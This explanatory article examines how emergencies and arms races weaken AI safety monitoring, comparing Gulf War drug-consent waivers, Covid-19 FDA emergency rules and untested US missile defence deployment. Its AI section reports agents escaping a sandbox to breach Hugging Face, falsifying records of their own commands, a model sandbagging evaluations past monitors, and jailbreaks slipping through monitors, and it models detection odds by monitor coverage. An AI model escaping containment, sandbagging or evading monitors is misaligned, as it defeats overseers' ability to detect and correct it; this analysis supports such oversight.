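# Relaxation of AI safety monitoring during geopolitical crises and wartime emergencies

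## AI safety monitoring and the ways an emergency can weaken it

AI safety monitoring is the set of checks that show whether an AI system is safe to use. It includes structured tests before release, observation of the system in use, and the people who do both. The work is slow and expensive and usually finds nothing dramatic, so it is an obvious thing to cut when a rival, an enemy or an attacker seems to leave no time for it. Some emergencies have instead led to new checks.

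### What the checks consist of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, usually run by the developer before release. Some evaluations look for capabilities, such as helping someone break into a network or make a pathogen, and others for tendencies, such as deceiving the user. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries, describes the usual methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which is easy to repeat and compare. In red-teaming, people play the adversary and adapt their attacks to the particular system. An audit is a formal review of whether a model, or the company behind it, meets a standard. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results, above all for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose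 models at a given time.

The results are less reliable than that use of them suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. Testers cannot foresee every use, models can score well on many benchmarks by taking shortcuts, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. A red team may also find nothing because it had too little access.

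So checking has to continue after release, and also inside the company, where AI agents now write code and run experiments with little supervision. Typically, a cheaper AI model reads the record of an agent's actions and flags whatever looks wrong, and a person or another program reviews the flags. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into coverage (how much of the activity the monitor reads), accuracy (how often it recognises harm in what it reads) and escalation (whether a flag reaches a reviewer soon enough to matter). A failure in any one of these is enough to let a harmful act through.

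Few people do this monitoring. Besides the developers' own staff, there are a handful of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR. In March 2026, METR placed one staff member at the AI company Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of its internal monitoring, which Charnock and colleagues consider the first assessment of its kind at a frontier developer. The main US government testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Voluntary agreements with developers let it test models before release and after deployment. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that officials pushed out its new head four days into the job.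 An administration could shrink such a body without asking Congress to repeal a law.

### Three kinds of pressure

A lasting arms race, a war and a sudden cyber emergency all create hurry, but on very different clocks.

When safeguards are relaxed to win an AI race, the relaxation has no natural end because the race has no end date. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes competition that drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though none of them gains by it overall. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the public argument for giving way to that pressure the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that if outrunning China (or, for Beijing, the United States) matters most, any safeguard that slows development is a liability. It cites Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation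 could "kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is bent on overtaking the United States by 2030.

War is more urgent and usually ends, but it also brings secrecy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap (2026)* points out that states hesitate to publicise where they use AI in security work, while developers face commercial and contractual pressure not to disclose failures in classified settings. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone dropped a safety check or whether one ever existed.

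A cyber emergency unfolds over days, sometimes hours, and its effect on monitoring is the hardest to predict because it depends on where the attack came from. If a hostile state is inside a power company's network, the defenders want the strongest model available, tested or not, but if an AI system itself broke in, the obvious response is to monitor AI systems more closely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* takes the second approach and proposes making tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and measures agreed in advance, the first phases of the country's emergency response.

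### Four forms of relaxation

The most visible form of relaxation is the waiver, a formal decision that a rule need not be followed in a given case or period. Someone has to sign it, which leaves a record of who waived the rule and when. Waivers are easy to grant when the rule is a department's own policy rather than a statute, and the Pentagon uses this flexibility in its 2026 AI strategy.

A shortened safety test is harder to notice than a cancelled one, because the test still takes place and is recorded as done, but the testers can learn less from it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate on site for two days but needed six. Under a firm two-day limit, they would still have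 produced a report, but it would have been based on less investigation.

A staff cut leaves the rules in place but removes the people who apply them. The same investigation suggests what can happen as a result. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyze, and Charnock and colleagues recount that the investigators had to hand much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

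Monitoring can also weaken when people stop following a rule that is still in force. No one signs anything, staffing looks normal, and the lapse comes to light through logs, a whistleblower or an accident. This kind of relaxation is the most likely to go uncounted, so any tally of emergency relaxations will overrepresent waivers.

Some changes don't fit neatly into any of these. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it continued to evaluate models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This withheld the results from the public but not from the government. Whether it weakened monitoring depends on who was expected to act on the results.

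### Why lost monitoring matters, with numbers

A lapse in monitoring is often recoverable when the fault is an ordinary one, because the software crashes or gives a wrong answer and users complain. Misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, may be harder to notice because a misaligned system may behave well wherever it is likely to be tested. OpenAI found that its Astra model could deliberately underperform on evaluations in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch this. Testers had prompted the model to do so, so the finding is evidence of an ability and not of an inclination. If evaluations can miss misalignment, monitoring in use has to find it. The stakes are also higher inside a developer, where Charnock and colleagues note that agents may have access to model weights, training runs and the safety tests themselves. An undetected act there could shape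 the next model or the tests it must pass.

The share of computing power a developer sets aside for monitoring limits how much AI activity it can check. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs 10% as much computing power as the system it watches. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional race scenario, uses these figures in a footnote. If the watched system uses nearly all the remaining computing power, reading everything it does would take about 10% of the total. The developer has set aside a tenth of that, so the monitor can read about 10% of the activity.

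Suppose the system commits five harmful acts, checks are assigned at random and independently of one another, and every check of a harmful act detects the harm. Each act has a 90% chance of going unread, so all five go unread with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the chance of catching at least one is about 41%. If the budget is halved, coverage drops to 5% and the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Detection becomes more likely than not after seven harmful acts at the full budget and after fourteen at half the budget.

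The assumption of perfect recognition is the easiest to replace with something measured. METR found that monitors caught 52% of harmful behaviour on average without access to the watched model's reasoning, and 80% with it. Putting those rates into the same sum gives the following chances of catching at least one act in five:

| Activity the monitor reads | Catches all the harm it reads | Catches 80% | Catches 52% |
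|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 5% | 23% | 18% | 12% |

If a monitor misses about half of the problems in what it reads, detection falls as much as it would if the monitoring budget were halved, and an emergency could easily cause both.

Assuming that each act has an independent chance of being caught is also generous. METR's tester found that basic jailbreaks (inputs written to defeat a model's safeguards) reliably got past Anthropic's monitors, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. A trick that works once will probably work five times. If all five acts run through one channel, and monitoring covers either all of that channel or none of it, the chance of catching at least one falls from 41% back to 10%.

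Developers also don't choose what to check at random. They run inexpensive monitors broadly and keep the stronger ones for work they judge risky. This beats random checking when they judge correctly, but when they don't, the chance of detection can be zero. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, which is far better coverage than in the example. Yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which the Hugging Face attack began. Investigators of that attack also estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands. Even when a monitor flags a problem, someone has to read the flag in time, and much monitoring happens after the event.

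The 10% is therefore not an estimate of what any company does today. The example shows the direction and rough size of the effect, but the real odds could be far better or far worse depending on where the gaps are.

### Five questions and a causal test

Emergencies differ so much that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each one: what triggered the change, what officials or managers relaxed, who authorized it, what happened afterward, and whether the rule was reinstated.

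The fourth question is easy to get wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence that loosening a restriction is safe. The evidence is even weaker when monitoring is loosened, because fewer checks also mean fewer recorded incidents. The question of whether monitoring has returned also needs some care, because a rule can be reinstated on paper after the staff who applied it have found other jobs.

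Even answering all of these questions does not show that the emergency caused the rule to be relaxed. That also depends on whether the rule would have been relaxed without the emergency. For example, Executive Order 14110 required companies training large models to share safety-test results with the US government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, and notes its reversal. The United States was competing with China at the time, but a new administration with a different view of regulation had just taken office and might well have scrapped the order anyway, so the reversal is at best a weak example of relaxation under pressure.

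The test applies equally to rules that tighten. By 3 August 2026 the White House had finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies. The disclosures can at most have sped up work already under way, because President Trump's instruction dates from June, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Dates are often the best evidence of whether an emergency caused a change. It also helps to know whether similar rules changed in places the emergency did not affect.

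### The case for relaxing the rules

There is a serious case for relaxing safety checks in an emergency, because delay can kill people too. If a model can find the vulnerability that attackers are using to shut down hospitals, people will be harmed during another month of evaluation, even though the evaluation report will not mention them. Wartime commanders face the same tradeoff with a defensive weapon that works most of the time.

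Some rules also deserve to be removed. Bengio and colleagues concede that evidence for the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management is limited, and that acting early on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work. A mandatory test that predicts little about real behaviour protects few people, however long it takes. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. People who do not share his politics could still think that some testing regimes would fit this description.

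Abiri replies that the time gained is of little use. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for a lead soon loses the lead as well. This seems right about permanent deregulation justified by the AI race, though leaders who see a two percent gap may conclude that every week counts. The argument is much weaker against a two-week exception during an attack, where the benefit is getting a hospital back online and nobody expects a lasting lead.

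The two arguments for relaxation also justify different actions. The argument that delay is killing people now supports suspending a rule until the danger passes, with a set date for restoring it. The argument that the rule never protected anyone supports repealing it, and officials could have made that argument before the emergency.

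## Medical safety rules waived in the Gulf War and the Covid-19 pandemic

In 1990 the US military asked to temporarily suspend a medical safety rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the civilian agency that approves medicines, agreed and set a time limit. The suspension ended on schedule, but fixing the rule that had allowed it took almost nine years. In 2020 the FDA relaxed other rules to deal with the Covid-19 pandemic and reversed two of those decisions within three months.

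### Pills and a vaccine for the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American troops began gathering in Saudi Arabia. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had already used such weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, so it might realistically use them on the troops. Military doctors wanted two products that the FDA had not approved for this purpose. Pyridostigmine bromide is a tablet that soldiers take before exposure to nerve gas so that antidotes given afterwards work better. Botulinum toxoid is a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism.

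Doctors already prescribed pyridostigmine for a muscle disease at about 900 milligrams a day, ten times what the soldiers would get, and laboratory workers had used the vaccine for over 20 years. But nobody knew whether either product would protect people from a weapon, because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to one. FDA's reviewers had to extrapolate from studies of monkeys and other animals.

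Both products were legally investigational, so soldiers had to give informed consent before receiving them. There was an exception where consent was "not feasible", but FDA had applied it only to patients in mortal danger who could not communicate, not to healthy soldiers who could refuse. In October 1990 Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's health chief, asked FDA to widen the exception. In his letter, reprinted in FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), he argued that a soldier who refused protection would endanger his unit as well as himself. Mendez added that a commander could not excuse such a soldier from the mission, and that sending him in unprotected would be indefensible.

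FDA issued the new rule on 21 December, and it took effect immediately. The Pentagon needed FDA's permission to waive consent, whereas it can waive its own AI rules itself. It had to apply to FDA's commissioner for each product, for use in a specific military operation, with the approval of an institutional review board (the ethics committee that vets research on people). The commissioner had to find that no satisfactory alternative existed and that withholding the product would be against the soldiers' own interests. A waiver lapsed after a year or at the end of the operation, whichever came first. The Pentagon also had to collect data on the products' use, and FDA promised to revoke the waiver if the data no longer supported it.

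The war almost certainly caused this change. The government later told a court that in the nearly 30 years of the consent requirement, the Pentagon had never before found that military needs might call for such an exception.

### One week to prepare

Commissioner David Kessler signed both waivers on 8 January 1991, according to *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter in a history by the research institute RAND. The appeals court that later heard the case dates one of them to 31 December 1990. The United Nations deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait expired on 15 January, and the air war began almost at once. More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine. The military gave only about 8,000 doses of the vaccine, mostly because it had so little.

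The best data on side effects come from one airborne corps, whose commanders told 41,650 soldiers to take the tablets. About half reported side effects, which most found tolerable, and the corps counted 483 clinic visits, or about one for every 86 soldiers. Iraq is not known to have used its chemical weapons in the war, so there is no comparable evidence on whether the tablets would have saved lives.

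The consent waiver depended heavily on a promise that soldiers, who would lose the right to refuse pyridostigmine, would each get a sheet explaining its risks and benefits. The Pentagon later admitted that it had not managed to distribute the sheets to hundreds of thousands of troops in the time available. In its own survey, 47% of respondents said they had received inadequate information, according to FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997). As a result, some soldiers took the wrong dose and others ignored the order to take the tablets.

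The commanders in the Gulf made the vaccine voluntary, although the waiver allowed them to give it without consent. They apparently did not tell the Pentagon until the fighting had stopped. Their chief surgeon, Robert Belihar, later explained that there was no point in making a vaccine mandatory when there was not enough for everyone at risk. His reasoning seems sensible, but making the vaccine voluntary undercut the legal basis for the waiver, which was that soldiers had to have the vaccine whether or not they wanted it. The Pentagon then needed documented consent, and it could not produce the signed forms.

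The military's other records were no better. Soldiers took the pyridostigmine tablets themselves, so no medic logged them. The military classified the list of units that received the vaccine, so medics left the vaccinations out of soldiers' permanent records. The number of doses shipped did not match the number given plus the number returned. After the war, the Army sent questionnaires about bad reactions to pyridostigmine to 42 hospital units. Only 23 replied, and most of those misread a key question and counted only their own medical staff.

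The review boards also failed as a check. In October 1990, a military board recommended giving the vaccine only with consent. A different military board then approved its use without consent. The FDA learned of the first decision after the war, and nine years later it still could not tell whether the second board had known about it.

### What the courts could do

A soldier in Saudi Arabia, suing as John Doe, challenged the rule on 11 January 1991. A district judge dismissed the case twenty days later, ruling that using the drugs was a military decision that courts should not review.

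In July 1991, the D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Doe v. Sullivan*. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Doe was asking whether a civilian agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, a question courts routinely answer. She decided it in the government's favour because Congress had not defined "not feasible", and the FDA could reasonably read it to include consent that was impracticable in combat.

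By then the war was over, and both waivers had ended automatically when the Pentagon notified FDA on 15 March that the operation had ended. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought there was nothing left to decide. Ginsburg replied that the rule was still in force and that any future waiver would probably also expire before a court could finish reviewing it. She also noted that neither agency had to publish a waiver request or decision, so soldiers might have no chance to sue before receiving the drug. An expiry date limits how long people are exposed to a waiver, but it also makes the waiver hard to challenge while it is in effect.

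### Nine years of repair

In 1996 a presidential committee on Gulf War veterans' illnesses found that both agencies had deliberated carefully before issuing the rule. But it criticised FDA for failing to devise anything better in the five years since the war, and it saw little chance of ever reliably establishing who had received what.

That gap mattered because many veterans had fallen ill and some suspected pyridostigmine. In 2008 a research committee chartered by Congress blamed the drug and pesticides. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says vaccine, pesticides caused Gulf War syndrome* quotes Lynn Goldman, a Johns Hopkins scientist who was not convinced, partly because there were no good records of where people had been and what they had been exposed to. The poor records made it harder for veterans to show that the drug had harmed them, and would have made it just as hard for the Pentagon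 to show that the drug was harmless, if it was.

The Pentagon also kept poor records in Bosnia, where it gave soldiers an unapproved vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis with their consent and without a waiver. Congress's auditors checked the permanent medical records of 588 people known to have received the vaccine and found no mention of it in 141 of them. FDA told the Pentagon that it had no confidence in the department's ability to meet its obligations. FDA had therefore relied on a monitoring system that worked poorly even without a war or a consent waiver.

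When FDA asked the public in 1997 what to do with the rule, 119 of 134 comments called for its repeal. Two supported keeping it as written, one of them from the Pentagon. In October 1998 Congress took the decision away from FDA's commissioner and reserved it for the President. The President can waive consent if obtaining it is not feasible or is contrary to the soldier's interests, or if national security requires a waiver. Decisions on the first two grounds must follow FDA's criteria. The statute set no criteria for national security, so a president could use that ground to avoid the new safeguards. The Defense Secretary must still notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver.

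A year later FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) revoked the old rule, which FDA said "did not work as intended", and set new criteria. They read like a list of what went wrong in the Gulf:

| Failure in 1990–91 | Requirement from 1999 |
|---|---|
| Many soldiers never got the information sheet | The Defense Secretary must certify that each soldier will get one before the drug |
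| Doses went missing and medical records were incomplete | The Pentagon must track the drug from supplier to recipient and record it in the medical file |
| A second military board approved what the first had not | The board must include at least three members from outside the federal government, and its minutes go with the request |
| No duty to publish a waiver | Public notice as soon as secrecy allows |
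| Weak follow-up of side effects | The Pentagon must assess the drug's effects on health afterwards |

The one-year limit stayed, and the Pentagon also had to show that it was seeking full approval for the drug, so that it would not need another waiver in the next war. On the same day, the FDA proposed approving some products on animal evidence where human trials would be unethical. It used this route in 2003 to approve pyridostigmine against the nerve agent soman.

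In 2003 a federal court applied the new arrangement in a case about the anthrax vaccine. It held that the Pentagon could not give troops a drug for an unapproved use without their consent unless the President had waived that requirement, according to LexPlug's *Doe v. Rumsfeld Case Brief*. The Pentagon never conceded that the original decision was wrong, though. *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs*, an article from the military news service DVIDS, reports that defence leaders would issue pyridostigmine again if the threat was imminent and they had nothing better.

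### Emergency use authorization

Soon afterwards, Congress created a more general mechanism, the emergency use authorization, which lets the FDA allow people to use a medicine, vaccine or test before full approval. A defence act of November 2003 introduced it for military emergencies. A 2004 law replaced that version and extended the power to domestic and public health emergencies.

Before FDA can authorize a product for emergency use, the health secretary has to declare that an emergency justifies it. FDA then considers each product separately. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2021), it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. FDA attaches conditions, such as telling recipients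 about the risks and reporting bad reactions. People can normally refuse the product, although the President can remove that option for the armed forces.

The effectiveness standard for an emergency authorization is that a product "may be effective". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) point to FDA's own guidance, which acknowledges that this takes less evidence than the standard for approval. A new drug normally needs substantial evidence from well-controlled studies. In an emergency, FDA can act on much less, and its officials largely decide how much less.

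An authorization ends when the secretary ends the declaration, or earlier if FDA revokes it because the product no longer meets the criteria or to protect public health. FDA's *FAQs* explains that a transition period then follows for disposing of stock, and that patients already receiving the product can continue. By 2020, authorizations had no fixed time limit, unlike the Gulf War waivers. A fixed limit would have been awkward in a pandemic of unknown length, but without one, someone has to decide to review the evidence again.

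### Antibody tests without review

The health secretary made the declaration for Covid-19 tests on 4 February 2020. Few tests were available. The one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had problems, and according to RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, FDA made it easier for other laboratories and manufacturers to develop their own only after that. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* blames FDA directly for the early shortage. Its writers are lawyers who represent test makers, so they have an interest in blaming FDA, but it is hard to deny that the delay did harm, because infected people were spreading the virus while hospitals had no means of identifying them.

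On 16 March FDA went further and let manufacturers sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any authorization. Manufacturers only had to validate the tests themselves, notify FDA and include certain warnings, while FDA's staff concentrated on tests for active infection. This relaxed the rules much more than an emergency authorization would have, because FDA skipped even the weaker review that Congress had designed for emergencies.

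By the end of March, 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA that they were selling antibody tests. A month later there were 164, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. Meanwhile, government officials were promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

Many of the antibody tests were poor. In *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance*, Whitman and colleagues (2020) tried ten rapid tests and two laboratory tests on blood taken before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 15.7%.

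At that error rate, most positive results are wrong when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected. A test that detects 90% of them and gives false positives for 15.7% of the other 950 would correctly identify 45 people and wrongly identify 149, so about three in four positive results would be wrong. Anyone who took a false positive as proof of immunity and went back to work could catch the virus and pass it on.

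FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. Commercial manufacturers now had to apply for an emergency authorization within ten business days. FDA also asked that tests detect at least 90% of past infections and give false positives in no more than 5% of uninfected people. These standards were a big improvement, but about half of the positive results in the example above would still be wrong.

In a February 2021 article quoted by the trade magazine MD+DI, senior FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel wrote that the March policy "was flawed". They concluded that such tests need authorization before they reach the market. According to a summary by RAPS, they also wanted the government to arrange independent evaluation of tests before the next outbreak, building on the FDA's work with the National Cancer Institute. This would ease the trade-off between speed and review.

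There is also some evidence that review improves tests. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) describes how FDA found design or validation problems in tests whose makers had applied for authorization, and helped many of the developers fix them. Customers discovered the problems with the unreviewed antibody tests.

### A failed drug and a successful vaccine

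On 28 March 2020, the FDA used the emergency procedure to let doctors give hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, from the national stockpile to hospitalised Covid-19 patients who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory results and small or uncontrolled studies. It was far too weak for normal approval, but officials judged that it met the lower standard for emergency use.

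In June the British RECOVERY trial reported that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In its final results, 27% of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, saying it was no longer reasonable to believe that the drug was effective or that its possible benefits outweighed its risks, which included dangerous heart rhythms.

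In a sense, the system worked, but the authorization itself did not produce the decisive evidence. Doctors who give a drug to everyone who seems likely to need it learn about some of its side effects, but without a comparison group they cannot tell whether it works. The RECOVERY trial could show whether the drug worked because British hospitals randomly assigned patients to treatments during the same emergency.

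The Covid-19 vaccines are the best argument for emergency authorization. The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and fully approved it on 23 August 2021. By August about half of all Americans were fully vaccinated. Without the emergency procedure, most of them would have gone without a vaccine through the winter and spring while the FDA completed its ordinary review.

Yet FDA required much more evidence for the vaccines than it had for hydroxychloroquine. It asked manufacturers for large randomised trials and for safety data covering a median of at least two months after the final dose. The Pfizer trial had about 44,000 participants and found the vaccine 95% effective against symptomatic disease. The statutory standard was still "may be effective", so officials chose to ask for far more than the law required. This was clearly right for products that hundreds of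 millions of healthy people would take, and it meant that FDA authorised the vaccines and hydroxychloroquine for "emergency use" on very different amounts of evidence.

### Why some mistakes lasted longer than others

| Relaxed rule | Time in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent waivers for the Gulf War | 66 days from 8 January 1991 | The Pentagon reported that the operation was over |
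| The rule that permitted those waivers | Almost nine years | A new statute and a replacement rule |
| Sale of antibody tests without review | 49 days | FDA changed its policy |
| Authorization of hydroxychloroquine | 79 days | FDA revoked it after a trial |

The expiry condition worked in 1991 only because the war was short. If the fighting had continued for three years, the Pentagon could have sought a renewal each January, and the FDA would have had to decide without the same missing records. An expiry date is useful because it forces a decision, but officials still need evidence to base that decision on.

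FDA had the power to revoke the relaxed rule in each of these cases. In 2020 it also had evidence from people who were not selling the product or asking for the waiver. University laboratories could obtain antibody tests and try them on stored blood, and the RECOVERY investigators had no stake in whether hydroxychloroquine worked. In the Gulf, the Pentagon requested the waivers, handed out the products and kept the records. It also classified some of the information outsiders would have needed to check its work.

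Some of the difference between the two cases is luck. Researchers can identify a bad antibody test in an afternoon and a useless Covid-19 drug within about a month, but a drug that causes chronic illness years later is much harder to detect. Even perfect records might not have settled the argument over pyridostigmine by 1999, but they would have let researchers compare soldiers who took it with soldiers who did not.

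The system for keeping such records has to be in place before it is needed. The Pentagon could not have built one or trained hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the week between the waivers and the war, and it could not do so that quickly under the 1999 rule either. If it has not done that work in peacetime, the Defense Secretary will have to choose between withholding the drug and making a false certification.

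## US missile defence fielded before it was fully tested

In the Gulf War the Pentagon needed another agency's permission to set aside a safety rule, but in January 2002 it exempted its missile defence programme from its own rules on buying and testing weapons, with no end date. By the end of 2004 it had eight interceptors in silos, though it had never tested their design against a target. It restored part of the normal oversight in 2020.

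Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the part of US missile defence that protects American territory from long-range missiles. *Shielded from Oversight* (Grego, Lewis and Wright, 2016), a critical history from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how it is meant to work. Satellites and radars detect a launch, and crews fire interceptors from Alaska or California. Each interceptor is a rocket carrying a "kill vehicle" of about 55 kilograms. In space, the kill vehicle separates from the rocket, searches for the warhead among debris and possible decoys, and steers into its path to destroy it by collision. All this must happen within about half an hour of the enemy launch.

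### The exemption of January 2002

Normally the Joint Chiefs of Staff establish that the military needs a new weapon, and the Pentagon compares ways of meeting the need. The developers then have to pass a series of milestones, including operational testing, which means trying the weapon under realistic conditions of use. At each step someone outside the programme can stop it.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld removed most of those steps in the memo that created the Missile Defense Agency. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002), the agency no longer had to follow the rules on detailed requirements for new weapons or report on schedules and costs, and the Pentagon's test office would not oversee many of its tests. The agency could also review its own performance and start or cancel projects by itself. Most importantly, it could put prototypes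 and test equipment into service without completing operational testing. It paid for them from research funds, which get less scrutiny than procurement money.

Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said the exemptions would spare the agency intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information. Other officials argued that nobody could make meaningful cost estimates for something so experimental. Senator Jack Reed suspected that the Pentagon wanted to avoid scrutiny.

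### The threat arguments

President Bush's directive *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense*, signed on 16 December 2002, ordered deployment to begin in 2004. It cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that threats had become harder to predict. It also argued that North Korea was pursuing long-range missiles to coerce the United States, and that the threat of retaliation might not deter leaders like North Korea's because they took more risks than the Soviet Union had.

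The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited a missile defence of the whole national territory. Bush announced in late 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, as Boese notes in *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*. The administration regarded the treaty as a relic of the Cold War. Withdrawal removed the legal obstacle to deployment but did not make deployment more urgent.

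The push for missile defence predates the September attacks, so they cannot have caused the programme. Bush said he had been determined to protect the country from such threats since his first day in office, nearly eight months before the attacks (RFE/RL, 2002). In 1999 Congress had already made it national policy to deploy an "effective" defence as soon as technology allowed. The attackers also used airliners, which GMD could not have stopped. Grego and colleagues more plausibly claim that the political climate after the attacks made it difficult for Congress to question the decision. They also note that the 2004 deadline fell just weeks before a presidential election. The emergency probably made the exemption easier to get and the schedule shorter, for a system the administration already wanted.

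The directive called recent test results "impressive". Prototypes had destroyed their targets in five of eight attempts, and the latest attempt had failed five days before Bush signed the directive.

### What oversight remained

Federal law still required operational testing before a major weapon could go into full production. The law did not stop the deployment, because the Missile Defense Agency fielded its interceptors as research equipment for "emergency or contingency use" and did not have to declare them ready for production. The Pentagon also treated all its missile defences as a single programme, so Grego and colleagues infer that every part, including the shorter-range systems, would have had to be ready for production before any part returned to the normal rules.

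Congress generally supported the President's approach but cut some of the money for early deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*. It had the Government Accountability Office (GAO) assess the agency's progress every year, and later pressed the Pentagon to have its test director review the test programme annually. These reviews gave Congress plenty of warnings, but neither the GAO nor the test director could halt a deployment.

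The test director heads the office of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose staff the Pentagon cut in 2025. The office reviews the agency's test plans and observes some tests. It publishes an assessment each year, with a classified version for officials, so it can contradict the agency in public. In September 2006 a kill vehicle struck its target a glancing blow. The agency counts the test as a success, but a later test director, Michael Gilmore, scored it as a hit that would not have destroyed the warhead.

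DOT&E can also reject a test plan. Its assessment for fiscal 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, records that it rejected one in December 2024 because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests. The Missile Defense Agency has since received money to replace an important test ship, which dealt with one of the main objections.

### Deployment before a successful test

When the agency put its first interceptors into silos in the summer of 2004, it had flight-tested only 67% of the kill vehicle's hardware and 62% of its software. All earlier tests had used slower substitute rockets, which put less stress on the kill vehicle. Two more prototype tests failed, in December 2004 and February 2005.

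The agency kept deploying kill vehicles and had fielded nearly all of the 24 it planned by September 2007, when the version in the silos made its first successful intercept. It then began fielding a second version before flight-testing it. That version failed both its intercept tests in 2010 and first succeeded in June 2014.

Some failures had simple causes. In the January 2010 test, the manufacturer, Raytheon, had failed to install a small part called a lockwire. Workers build each kill vehicle by hand in about 130,000 steps, so such mistakes are easy to make and expensive to fix. In 2007 the agency blamed poor quality control on schedule pressure and the streamlined acquisition process. Its own account is unusually direct evidence that relaxing the rules did damage.

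The December 2010 test failed because the thrusters that steer the kill vehicle made it vibrate, which upset its guidance. Engineers had seen signs of the problem in eight earlier tests, starting in 2001, and had tried several fixes while deployment continued. The missing lockwire may also have delayed them by a year, because the January test failed before it could expose the guidance fault.

After the second failure, the agency's director, Patrick O'Reilly, stopped deliveries of the new version until it passed an intercept test three and a half years later. GAO calculated that the cost of demonstrating this version rose from $236 million for its first test to $1.981 billion, including resolving the failures and retrofitting interceptors. The agency still accepted some known defects, including wiring that could corrode and cause a kill vehicle to fail.

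The whole programme had cost about $53 billion over 25 years by October 2020, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020). Much of that would have been necessary at any pace. The cancelled attempt to build a better kill vehicle is harder to excuse, because experts inside and outside the project had repeatedly warned of its technical problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*.

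### Twenty tests in 24 years

| Period | What the agency tested | Intercept tests | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | Prototypes, before the deployment order | 8 | 5 |
| 2004–2005 | Prototypes, during the first deployment | 2 | 0 |
| 2006–2008 | First fielded kill vehicle | 3 | 2 |
| 2010–2013 | Second version twice, refurbished first version once | 3 | 0 |
| 2014–2023 | Second version and its upgrades | 4 | 4 |

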